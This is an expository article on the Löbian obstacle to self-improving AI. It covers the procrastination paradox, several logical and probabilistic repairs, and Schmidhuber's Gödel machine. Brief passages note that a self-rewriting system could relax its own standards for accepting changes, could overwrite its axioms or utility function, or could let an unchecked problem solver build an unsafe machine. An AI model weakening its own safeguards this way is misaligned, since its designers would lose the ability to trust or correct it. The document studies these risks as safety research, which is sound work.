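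Commenters questioned whether only proofs could achieve this. One pointed out that the total risk can stay small if the risk of each rewrite falls quickly enough. If the chance of failure is 1 in 100 at the first rewrite, 1 in 1,000 at the second, 1 in 10,000 at the third and so on, the total is just over 1%. Another proposed a random process in which a possible step away from failure balances every possible step towards it, which can keep the total risk low over very many steps. Fallenstein replied that this seemed to restate the problem, since it did not explain how to make an agent behave that way. The commenter answered that the restatement at least suggests methods, such as letting an agent take a risk only if it expects to gain information that will reduce later risks. The objection still has some force, because the argument about a billion rewrites shows that the risks must not keep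 adding up, but not that only proofs can prevent this.

A proof also does not remove the agent's uncertainty about the world. Hibbard notes that such an agent still has to start with assumptions about which environments are likely, and that it has to assume its memory is reliable even to find a correlation between its actions and its observations. In the register example, T can prove that 2 × 6 = 12, but the agent also has to assume that the registers will store the numbers it writes. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the paper's formal language is a poor fit for most real environments outside a computer chip.

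Human reasoning might also avoid Löb's theorem because it lacks the properties that the proof requires. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) develops this idea for agents that have imperfect information and don't always know whether they know something. Its logic omits the rule behind line 5 of the proof above, which takes an agent from believing something to believing that it believes it, so Löb's theorem can no longer be derived. This logic may well be a more realistic model of people, who often cannot list their own beliefs. But it doesn't help an agent that acts on formal proofs in a theory like PA. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, and PA can prove the result of any such calculation, so line 5 holds even if the designer doesn't want it to.

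Critics also doubt that advanced AI systems will work like theorem provers. MIRI agreed that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended the approach as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, an interview MIRI published in August 2013, Fallenstein expected a self-improving AI to use something very much like formal proofs to be confident enough in most of its rewrites.

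Yudkowsky concedes in the announcement that a realistic AI would work very differently from the agents in the paper, but defends studying them with an analogy to chess. Someone who can describe how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is still far from being able to build Deep Blue. But someone who can't describe this must be confused about the rules of chess or about what a chess program has to compute, and so has no hope of building a practical one. Yudkowsky admits that the analogy may not hold for self-modifying AI. Deep Blue used a cut-down version of the unlimited method, which searches all possible continuations. There is less reason to expect a practical self-improving system to be a cut-down version of an agent that proves theorems about its successors.

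Recent writers on self-improving AI still cite the obstacle, but they mostly no longer demand proofs. An agent can fully certify a successor that uses a weaker theory, or one whose behaviour it can check directly, so *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) overstates the obstacle when it says that full certification of a successor is impossible. The paper requires only approximate trust over a limited number of steps. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites the work on tiling as an account of how agents might justify trusting successors that they cannot fully simulate. It warns that a system that changes its own method of improvement may also relax its standards for accepting changes, so any guarantees about the old method need checking again. The survey leaves open how well such safeguards survive long series of rewrites in systems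 built on language models.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say in their paper that they do not expect the Löbian obstacle to prevent anyone from building AI. In the discussion of the announcement, Yudkowsky added that working on the problem might not bring safe AI closer, because people who knew how to build safe AI might solve the problem along the way. He valued the problem because it was precise enough that researchers could test a proposed solution by trying to prove that it worked.

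## Attempts to let trust continue through endless rewrites

An agent that approves only successors with weaker theories than its own eventually has none left to approve. Since 2013, researchers have looked for designs that avoid this. Moser and colleagues describe the goal as reasoning about successors "without collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism". The Löbian obstacle is a case of conservatism, since the agent rejects even a copy of itself. But an agent can also trust its successors so freely that it approves a plan that obviously won't work.

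### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky gave an example of excessive trust in 2013 and called it the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants a certain button pressed but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. We can assume that it presses the button by default and waits only if it can prove that waiting is at least as good. The agent reasons as follows:

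1. If it waits now, its program will either press the button at the next step or wait again.
2. If the program presses the button, the goal is achieved.
3. If the program waits again, it must have proved that the button will still get pressed. Whatever it proves is true, so the button will get pressed.
4. Either way, the button gets pressed, so it is fine to wait now.

The agent therefore waits. The same proof is available at every later step, so it waits forever.

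Step 3 uses the soundness schema, the claim that whatever the program proves is true. An agent that uses ZFC cannot prove this about ZFC, so it has no proof that waiting is acceptable, and it presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the paradox, and that a good repair must not bring the paradox back. The finite chain of theories passes this test. An agent that uses T7 can wait for a successor that uses T6, and so on down to T0, but the agent that uses T0 cannot justify waiting, so one of the agents presses the button by the eighth step.

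Some readers doubt that the paradox matters. In the discussion under the forum post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one commenter compares it to a recursion without a base case, where each call hands the work to another and none returns. Another questions whether agents could pass a task on forever in real life. A reply suggests that people see at once that somebody has to press the button, so a formal model that misses this has not captured how people reason. A known deadline would remove the paradox, because the last agent before the deadline would have to press. But the paradox also shows that the agent has proved something false about its successors, which would be worrying in any setting.

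### Guarded theories

The finite chain ends because it starts at some level and goes down. We could try to avoid this with a sequence that has no bottom. Let T₋₁ be PA plus the soundness schema for T₋₂, let T₋₂ be PA plus the soundness schema for T₋₃, and so on. Kleene's recursion theorem lets us define this sequence even though there is no first theory to start from. It provides a program that takes n and lists the axioms of the nth theory, using its own text to describe the next one. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Stiennon reports a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind.

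All the theories in this sequence are inconsistent. Let S be the statement that they are all inconsistent. If PA proves S, then so does every theory in the sequence, because they all contain PA. Each theory then proves that the next one is inconsistent, but it also proves, from its soundness schema, that the next one is consistent. So each theory is inconsistent, and S is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if S is provable in PA, then S". By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

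Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper avoids this by putting a condition, or guard, in front of each schema. We can use the guard "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC". The theory T₋₅ then trusts T₋₆ only if the number 5 does not code such a proof. PA can check any particular number, so T₋₅ can drop the guard and use the whole schema. But PA cannot prove that every number passes, because that would mean proving ZFC consistent. It therefore cannot prove that every theory in the sequence trusts the next, so the argument for S fails.

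If ZFC is consistent, so are these theories. An agent that uses T₋₁ can approve a successor that uses T₋₂, which can approve one that uses T₋₃, and so on indefinitely. Every agent in the chain can still prove everything that PA proves, and the designers can start from a stronger theory than PA if they want every successor to keep more mathematics.

The drawback is that every theory in the sequence proves that ZFC is inconsistent. If we added the assumption that ZFC is consistent to all of them, all the guards would hold at once, and the earlier argument would show that the enlarged theories are inconsistent. So the original theories must refute the assumption. They prove that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, yet for each particular number they prove that it does not. This is not a contradiction, because a proof is finite and cannot check infinitely many numbers one by one.

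An agent with this false belief could approve a successor that searches for a contradiction in ZFC before doing anything useful. The agent also fails the button test. An agent that uses T₋₁ can argue that its successor will either press the button or prove in T₋₂ that the button will get pressed. Because the agent trusts T₋₂, it can conclude that the button will get pressed in either case. Every later agent can argue the same way.

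### An unspecified number of steps

A construction by Fallenstein in the same paper lets every agent use the same theory, called Tκ. It adds to PA a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. Tκ also assumes a limited form of trust in its own proofs, in which if κ is above 0 and Tκ proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1.

Suppose that an agent may act only after proving that nothing forbidden will happen during the next κ steps, and that building a successor with the same rule takes one step. The successor will act only after proving that the κ steps after it takes over are safe. Because of the discount, the parent can conclude only that κ − 1 of those steps are safe. But it can check the building step directly, which brings the total to κ. The parent may therefore build the successor, which can use the same argument to approve another.

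Löb's theorem does not apply, because it concerns a theory that proves "if φ is provable, then φ", and Tκ proves only that a weaker version of φ follows. If φ doesn't mention κ, it is not weakened, but it still follows only if κ is above 0. When φ is 0 = 1, this means that Tκ proves "if κ is above 0, then Tκ is consistent", but it cannot prove that κ is above 0.

Unlike the guarded theories, Tκ is sound. If κ is 0, its extra axioms hold trivially, so everything it proves is true for κ = 0. That makes the axioms true for κ = 1, so everything it proves is also true for κ = 1, and so on for every whole number. If an agent proves in Tκ that κ steps are safe, designers reasoning outside Tκ can therefore conclude that any number of steps is safe.

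The agent itself knows only that it will be safe for some number of steps, which might be zero. We can't fix this by adding the axiom that κ is above 0, since Tκ would then prove its own consistency. Even so, the agent cannot approve a plan that leads to disaster at step 1,000, because κ might be larger than that. It also passes the button test, because it cannot rule out that κ is 0. It therefore cannot rely on a successor's proof that the button will get pressed, and has to press the button itself.

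### Trusting only some kinds of statement

Another repair keeps the guard but replaces the soundness schema with a single, weaker statement that the next theory is consistent. It appears in Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note on work with Paul Christiano from the same December 2013 workshop. In the sequence F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on, Fₙ is PA plus the axiom that if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then the next theory is consistent. As before, each theory can prove its own guard, so each proves that the next one is consistent.

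A Π1 statement says that something never happens, where a finite computation would reveal it if it did. If a consistent theory that includes PA proves a Π1 statement, the statement is true, because otherwise the theory could also prove that the event happens, which would be a contradiction. If the world is computable, "the agent never destroys the world" is a Π1 statement. Since F1 proves that F2 is consistent, F1 can conclude that any Π1 statement F2 proves is true. An agent whose goal is to avoid disaster can therefore approve a successor that uses the next theory, and this can continue forever.

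Fallenstein's proof that F1 is consistent is short:

1. Work in ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of 0 = 1.
2. The guard of Fₙ fails, so Fₙ adds nothing to PA. The theory before it amounts to PA plus the consistency of PA, the one before that adds the consistency of this enlarged theory, and so on back to F1. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.
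3. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, F1 is consistent. This is the same as proving that if F1 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
4. Now suppose that F1 really is inconsistent. ZFC can check the contradiction, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, F1 is too. If F2 contained a contradiction, F1 could prove that it did, but F1 also proves F2 consistent, so F1 would be inconsistent. F2 is therefore consistent, and the same reasoning applies to each later theory. It follows that the added axioms are true, so all the theories are sound. The argument showing that the guarded theories prove ZFC inconsistent does not work here, because it relied on each theory trusting the next one's theorem that ZFC is inconsistent, and that theorem is not a Π1 statement.

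Each successor can still prove slightly less than the agent before it, since F1 proves that F2 is consistent and F2 cannot prove its own consistency. But logicians measure the strength of theories by ordinals, and the ordinals never rise along this sequence. They can fall only finitely many times, so from some point on all the theories have the same strength by this measure. Fallenstein conjectured that the ordinal never falls.

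Fallenstein and Soares extend this repair to agents that seek a high total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The total can be at most 10, and everything after the first 50 steps can add only about 0.05. A new plan is then at least as good as the old one exactly when, for all times s and t, the new plan's reward up to s, plus the most it could earn afterwards, is at least the old plan's reward up to t. If the rewards are computable, we can check each pair of times by a finite calculation, so the claim that the new plan is at least as good is a Π1 statement.

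These theories don't let an agent trust a proof that something will eventually happen. An agent that wants a button pressed at some point must press it itself rather than rely on its successor, so it passes the test. But it would also reject a successor with a good plan to press the button later, unless it can check the plan directly.

*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) discusses a theorem that limits how far this trust can extend. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is an x such that every y has a certain property". One statement of this form is that, after some step, the agent never makes another mistake. No program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each one proves the next 2-consistent. Sound theories are 2-consistent, and a theory that proves the whole soundness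 schema for the next one also proves it 2-consistent. So no change of guard could make the theories T₋₁, T₋₂ and so on sound while keeping their full trust in each other.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent could also give up certainty, an approach Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász took in 2013. In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), MIRI called their result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. If it could, it could also form a sentence meaning "I am not true", which would lead to a contradiction.

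Their system assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P itself. P obeys the usual laws of probability and a reflection principle: if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b". For example, if P(φ) is 0.62, then P must assign probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between 0.6 and 0.7".

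The paradoxical sentence for this system is "you assign me probability below 30%". Call it G. There are three cases:

- If P(G) is below 0.3, the system is certain that it is below 0.3. But that is what G says, so P(G) must be 1.
- If P(G) is above 0.3, the system is certain that it is above 0.3. It is then certain that G is false, so P(G) must be 0.
- If P(G) is exactly 0.3, the principle requires only certainty that P(G) lies in any interval around 0.3, such as 0.29 to 0.31 or 0.2999 to 0.3001. The system can remain unsure whether P(G) is slightly below 0.3 or not.

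The first two cases are impossible, so P(G) is 0.3. The system therefore assigns a 30% chance to P(G) being below 0.3. It can determine its own probabilities to any desired accuracy but not exactly, and this small uncertainty prevents the contradiction.

The same uncertainty blocks Löb's theorem. Its proof goes from "L is provable" to "it is provable that L is provable". The corresponding step here would go from "L has probability at least 0.9" to certainty that L has probability at least 0.9. The reflection principle gives certainty only that the probability is above 0.9 minus some margin, which can be as small as we like but never zero. Because L refers to the exact threshold, this weaker certainty isn't enough to complete the proof.

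The proof that such a P exists does not provide a way to compute it. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, another forum post, also shows a limit on what P can believe about itself. P cannot assign any positive probability to being coherent while satisfying a certain inner reflection principle, which is a belief held by P that it satisfies a reflection principle. A weaker principle might still work.

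The system also fails the button test. Fallenstein and Soares report that it faces nearly the same paradox as systems based on proof. The post on reflective oracles gives a simpler version. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to return 1, even if that program consults the oracle, and it can answer at random in borderline cases. Each agent in an infinite sequence uses the oracle and presses the button if the probability that some later agent will press it is below 1. Otherwise, the agent may press it or not.

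Suppose the oracle's probability that a given agent or a later one will press the button is below 1. Then its probability that a later agent will press is also below 1, so the given agent presses. That makes the first probability 1, a contradiction. The oracle must therefore assign probability 1, at every point in the row, to someone pressing the button from there on. But every agent can then wait, and the oracle's answers remain consistent even if nobody ever presses.

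The post mentions Fallenstein's suggestion to consider only goals for which very late actions make little difference. If each step of delay reduces the value of a press by 10%, a press after 100 steps is worth less than 0.00003 of an immediate one, and waiting forever is worth nothing. But this doesn't suit every goal. A commenter asks whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts forever.

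### Assertible instead of true

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver proposes replacing truth with assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. The theory has a rule for inferring "φ is assertible" from any sentence φ, but no rule for the reverse inference. It also doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, the theory can prove that all its theorems are assertible by showing that its axioms are assertible and that each step of a proof preserves assertibility. This is compatible with Löb's theorem because the theory concludes that φ is assertible, which is weaker than φ.

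Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that "φ is assertible" permits any action that φ would permit. Suppose an assistant using the same theory reports a proof that 2 and 6 are the correct register settings. Under the old rule, the agent would have to check the proof line by line. Under the new one, it can infer that the claim is assertible and set the registers. If the underlying axioms of arithmetic are true, no false statement of arithmetic becomes assertible. Consistent axioms don't guarantee this, because with PA plus the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1", the theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

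Approving a successor that acts on its own is harder. Weaver assigns the agents numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each 1 larger than the next. The first agent must prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, meaning it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. When an agent relies on its successor's proof, it adds one layer of assertibility, which matches the difference between their numbers, so all the agents can use the same theory.

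A sequence of ordinary whole numbers can't keep falling by 1 forever. The theory is consistent only because any single proof uses finitely many of these numbers. Weaver admits that the solution is nonstandard and doubts that a standard one exists. The solution also doesn't seem to prevent procrastination. An agent may activate its successor if it can prove that the successor will act in some way, and activating another successor counts as acting.

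### Weaker arithmetic

Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply to theories that contain enough arithmetic, so another option is to use a theory with less. The logician Dan Willard built theories that can prove their own consistency because they do not assume that the basic operations of arithmetic always give a result. Some of these theories assume that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two have a product. Their consistency proofs cover only semantic tableaux, a style of proof that does not reuse earlier results. Others do not even assume that every number has a next one, and some of these can rule out contradictions in ordinary proofs.

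Some of these theories can prove translated versions of every Π1 statement that PA proves. Yet a theory's proof of its own consistency may not be enough even for an agent that only has to avoid disaster. Fallenstein's repair for such an agent assumes only consistency, but it uses PA's ability to follow any finite run of a program. A weaker theory may be unable to prove that the numbers needed to describe a very long run exist. Its consistency proof would then not establish that a successor's theorems about that run are true.

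### Learning to trust later beliefs

Logical induction, a method published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market and revises them each day, so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A slow theorem prover supplies new results, but the prices often get close to the right answer long before the prover reaches it.

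The method learns to trust its own later probabilities. In the long run, its present probability for a statement φ, given that its probability for φ a thousand days later will be above 90%, is about 90% or more. A small blur around the 90% threshold prevents sentences like G from causing a contradiction. The method also becomes nearly certain that PA has no short proof of a contradiction, where "short" on day n can mean up to 10ⁿ symbols, or any other computable bound. But its probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction at all stays below 1, even in the limit.

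This is a much more natural form of self-trust than a theory with unspecified numbers in it, and it comes with an algorithm. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they do not show that any particular rewrite is safe. They also cover only beliefs, whereas an agent that chooses actions must consider how its successor's choices will change the facts, as the button example shows.

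### Estimates that later arguments can overturn

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* proposes a heuristic estimator, which gives a best guess instead of a proof. The estimator takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and revises its estimate when given new arguments. It treats two things as unrelated unless an argument connects them.

For example, we can estimate how often x and x + 2 are both prime. About one number in nine near 10,000 is prime. If the two events are independent, both numbers are prime about once in 85 cases, so we should expect about one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, but one of those two numbers must be even. An estimator given this argument should lower its estimate to zero.

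The 2022 paper lists six properties a good estimator should have. For instance, it should respect proofs, and its estimates should not change when arguments are repeated or reordered. The paper reports no known estimator with all six properties. It also says that not every valid argument can be expected to improve an estimate, so an agent judging rewrites would still need some protection against a suggester that presents only the arguments in a successor's favour.

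### Agents that don't know what they know

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* replaces the rule that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. The new rule is that an agent believes φ only if, as far as it can tell, it might know φ. Requiring the agent to be sure that it knows φ would bring back both the old rule and Löb's theorem.

The logic also makes two common assumptions about knowledge, that whatever an agent knows is true and that an agent knows every theorem of the logic. These lead to a contradiction even without the missing rule. The contradiction comes from the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, the sentence would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know it, and the sentence is true. But this proof uses only the logic's own assumptions, so the sentence is a theorem and the agent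 does know it.

The paper requires its agents to be able to reason about self-referential sentences, so its account of knowledge fails by its own standard. The account of belief avoids this contradiction because it does not assume that beliefs are true. But for the same reason, it gives an agent no grounds to trust a successor's beliefs.

### Four tests for a repair

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper set out four desiderata, or desired properties, for an agent that reasons about itself and its successors:

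- Indefinite tiling means that the agent can approve successors of the same design without end.
- Coherent quantified belief means that if the agent knows it can prove φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on for every number, it also believes that φ holds for every number.
- Reflective trust means that if the agent knows it can prove φ, it can rely on φ without writing out the proof, which might be far too long.
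- Naturalistic trust means that if the agent knows that another machine with the same reasoning has proved φ, it can rely on φ without checking the proof.

Weaver proves that no consistent theory as strong as PA fully satisfies the requirement of coherent quantified belief. Let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in this theory". The theory can prove that it proves φ(n) for every n. If n does not code such a proof, the theory can check this. If n does, then the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). An agent that concluded from this that φ(n) holds for every n would have proved its own theory consistent. We can therefore ask for at most a restricted or approximate version of the requirement.

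| Repair | Indefinite tiling | Coherent quantified belief | Reflective and naturalistic trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded theories T₋₁, T₋₂, … | yes, with a false belief about ZFC | for proofs in later theories | for proofs in later theories |
| Tκ | yes, for safety over κ steps | with κ reduced by 1 | with κ reduced by 1 |
| Fallenstein's F1, F2, … | yes, for Π1 goals | for Π1 statements proved in later theories | for Π1 statements proved in later theories |
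| Probabilistic reflection | fails the button test | no, as the button test shows | to within any chosen margin |
| Weaver's assertibility | yes, with unspecified numbers | as grounds for action | as grounds for action |
| Logical induction | not established | no, since it stays unsure that PA is consistent | for its own later beliefs, in the long run |

Fallenstein's sequence seems the best choice for an agent whose main task is to avoid harm. Its theories are true, its chain of successors never ends, and it excludes the goals that lead to procrastination. But an agent usually also has to get something done. For goals with no deadline and no loss from delay, the agent would still have to check its successor's plan directly.

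In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem, and some recent work no longer aims for one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes probabilistic reflection as only a partial way around the obstacle, and proposes a design that does not depend on a system proving its own reasoning sound.

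## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

The best-known design for a program that rewrites itself based on proofs is at least ten years older than most of the repairs in the previous section. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003, last revised 2006) describes a program that can change any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements, as soon as it has proved that the change is worthwhile. On the website Serious Science, Schmidhuber explains that the right software turns any ordinary computer into a Gödel machine, and that the result is no more powerful than a Turing machine.

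### A problem solver and a proof searcher

The machine has a single life of T time steps, and its designers may or may not know T in advance. At each step it carries out one elementary operation. Some operations read inputs from the environment or send outputs to it, and some inputs count as rewards. The goal is to maximise utility, which normally means the total reward the machine can expect from the present step until the end of its life:

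> u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here t is the present step, s is everything in the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, and r(t) is the reward at step t. E is the expected value given s and Env, an average over what might happen. The designers can choose a different utility function, such as one that considers only the worst case, as long as they can write it as a formula.

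At the start, two programs share the machine's time. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for a switch program, which would carry out a rewrite, together with a proof that running it is worthwhile.

Only rewrites need a proof. The problem solver can act on the outside world without one, so the rule doesn't stop a bad problem solver from driving a robot off a cliff or building a second, unsafe machine.

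A machine with only one lifetime can't spend it testing a rewrite and then go back, so Schmidhuber proposes replacing such tests with proofs of how they would turn out. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that his analysis accounts for the time spent searching for a proof, which the machine could have used to collect rewards.

### What the axioms describe

To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs a theory that covers both itself and its surroundings. Schmidhuber's theory has six groups of axioms:

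- Hardware axioms describe how each operation changes the memory. One of them might state that the instruction pointer, the number that shows which instruction comes next, goes up by 1 unless a particular bit signals a jump.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each operation and the value of each input. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
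- Environment axioms express what the designers assume about the world. They can be as weak as the assumption that some computable probability distribution governs it, or they can specify its behaviour completely.
- Standard axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of the memory at step 1, including the machine's original program.
- Utility axioms define u.

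The program contains axioms that describe the program itself, which is possible for the same reason that quines are possible. As in the register example, a proof can still lead to a bad rewrite if the axioms about the environment are wrong.

### Six instructions for building a proof

The proof searcher doesn't list proofs one by one in order of length. It tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A short technique can produce a very long proof, for instance by repeating the same few steps for every number up to a million. A technique can read any part of the memory and do ordinary calculations in a scratch area. For the proof itself and the rewrite, it has six special instructions:

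| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `get-axiom(n)` | adds the nth axiom to the proof |
| `apply-rule(k, m, n)` | applies the kth rule of inference to theorems m and n and adds the result |
| `delete-theorem(m)` | removes theorem m to free memory |
| `set-switchprog(m, n)` | makes bits m to n of the scratch area the current switch program |
| `check()` | starts the rewrite if the latest theorem justifies it and there is enough time |
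| `state2theorem(m, n)` | adds a theorem stating what bits m to n of the memory contain at a certain time |

If a technique tries to apply a rule where it doesn't fit, the machine interrupts the technique. This keeps invalid steps out of the proof, so the machine doesn't have to verify the finished proof separately.

The last instruction, `state2theorem`, is unusual because it turns an observation into a theorem. Without it, the machine would have to derive the present contents of its memory from the contents at step 1, and it could not use what it has learned from the environment. But some parts of the memory change while the machine reads them. Reading the instruction pointer, for example, takes several instructions, and each one moves the pointer. So the instruction first checks whether the bits will stay the same long enough, and attaches a time to the theorem. In Schmidhuber's example,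 a proof technique calls `state2theorem` at step 7,770,000 and gets a theorem about step 7,775,555, because the preparations take 5,555 steps.

### Dividing time among the techniques

The searcher can't run one technique to the end before starting the next, since some techniques never finish. Schmidhuber's method, Bias-Optimal Proof Search, gives every technique a probability in advance. If the language has K instructions, a technique made of l instructions can get the probability 1/Kˡ, which favours short techniques. The search runs in phases numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, it runs each technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 1/2ⁱ for at most 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, and clears the scratch area after each one.

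A technique with probability 1/8 first runs in phase 3, for at most one step. It gets two steps in phase 4, four in phase 5 and 1,024 in phase 13. If it needs 1,000 steps to finish its proof, it succeeds in phase 13. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps, and all thirteen phases together take fewer than 16,400, not counting the clearing. The machine therefore finds the proof in about 16 times as long as the technique needs by itself, with no advance information about which technique will work.

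In general, this factor is roughly proportional to 1/P(w). It doesn't grow with the difficulty of the theorem, so Schmidhuber calls the search optimal up to a constant. But the factor can be enormous. In a language with 16 instructions, a 20-instruction technique has a probability of 1/16²⁰, which makes the factor more than 10²⁴.

Earlier methods of this kind, including Marcus Hutter's, use a fixed search program and can never remove such constants. A Gödel machine can, at least in principle, because it can prove theorems about its own proof searcher and use them to replace it with a faster one. If a rewrite leaves the searcher in place, the machine can also save the proof technique that succeeded. In one version, the searcher spends half its time on techniques that begin with the most recent successful one and the other half on new techniques.

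### The target theorem

The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving a target theorem. For a switch program that will start at time t₁, this is:

> u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory, normally 0, that controls whether the rewrite happens. The symbol ⊕ means taking the memory state at t₁ and setting this bit to the value shown. The left side is the expected utility if the switch program takes over at t₁, and the right side is the expected utility if the current program continues, including its search for other switch programs.

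When a technique calls `check()`, the machine tests whether the latest theorem has this form and whether there is still time before t₁. If so, it sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to the switch program. This is the only way to set the bit or start the switch program. A correct proof that arrives too late is useless because the machine can no longer choose between the two futures the proof compares.

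The switch program may rewrite the problem solver, the proof searcher and everything else except the clock and the area reserved for inputs. Zhang and colleagues note that this includes the text of the axioms, so only the proof requirement protects them. The same is true of the utility function. Schmidhuber argues that the machine won't replace it with one that gives huge rewards for nothing, because the present utility function determines whether the replacement is an improvement.

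### An invented example

Schmidhuber describes an environment where the best strategy is to keep pressing a lever, and a problem solver that first spends a long time preparing. The numbers below are invented to show how the target theorem works in such a case.

The machine runs for 1,000 seconds and earns points only by holding down a lever, at 1 point per second. Its problem solver doesn't touch the lever until it finishes its preparations at second 600. At second 90, the proof searcher is evaluating a switch program that would start at second 100, take 20 seconds to install, and then hold the lever down until the end, earning 880 points.

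To prove the target theorem, the machine must also find an upper limit on what it could earn by continuing to search. Suppose the hardware axioms imply that no other switch program can take control before second 150, because the machine needs at least 50 seconds to find and check another proof. It can't hold the lever before then, so it can earn at most 850 points by continuing, even if it later finds a perfect program. Since 880 is more than 850, the machine can prove the target theorem without working out what the search would find.

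Now suppose the searcher is instead considering a program that holds the lever only half the time and never searches again. If the search would otherwise find the full-time program and have it working after second 220, the possible results are:

| What happens after second 100 | Points |
|---|---|
| The old problem solver continues and the search finds nothing | 400 |
| The half-time program takes over | 440 |
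| The search continues and later installs the full-time program | 780 |
| The full-time program takes over at once | 880 |

A Gödel machine has to compare the half-time program, which earns 440 points, with continuing to search, which earns 780. The target theorem for the half-time program is therefore false, and a sound theory can't prove it. A machine that compared the program only with its old problem solver, which earns 400 points, would accept the rewrite.

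### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's main theorem makes this comparison general:

> If the designers can write the utility function as a formula and the machine's theory is consistent, then whenever the machine proves a target theorem and carries out the rewrite, starting the switch program has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different program later.

The proof follows directly from what the target theorem means. If waiting would lead to a better switch program, and the gain were worth the delay, the right side of the target theorem would already include that gain. The theorem would then be false, and the machine could not prove it. So the machine never accepts a small improvement that would make it miss a larger one its own search was about to find.

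The same reasoning covers later rewrites. The left side of the target theorem counts all rewards over the rest of the machine's life, including those that depend on how the new program later changes itself. A proof that the rewrite is worth making therefore accounts for any harm from later rewrites. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the levels of self-improvement into one, since the machine doesn't need a separate theory about improving the way it improves.

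Here, "globally optimal" means better than waiting for this particular search, not better than every possible program. Suppose the searcher in the example is so slow that it would not find the full-time program until second 900. Continuing then earns 400 points, so the half-time program is better than waiting. If the machine can prove this, it accepts the half-time program, never searches again, and ends up with 440 points when it could have had 880. The theorem still holds, because a slow search makes waiting less valuable.

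The theorem also requires more than consistency. A consistent theory, such as PA with the added axiom "PA proves 0 = 1", can prove false statements, and a false target theorem could lead to a bad rewrite. Consistency is enough if the machine's life has a known length, the axioms describe the environment correctly, and the theory can calculate both sides of the target theorem's comparison, because a theory that proved a false target theorem could then also disprove it. Otherwise, we have to assume that the target theorems it proves are true.

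Schmidhuber also allows a weaker target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine accept any rewrite that doesn't make things worse. He gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route to the supermarket, but it can change its evening plans to leave now and work out the route later.

### No promise that any rewrite will happen

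The theorem covers rewrites that the machine has proved worthwhile, but it does not imply that there will be any. Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never prove a target theorem, and that we usually don't know in advance whether a given problem solver has a provable improvement. If there is none, the machine keeps its original problem solver and spends part of its running time searching without success.

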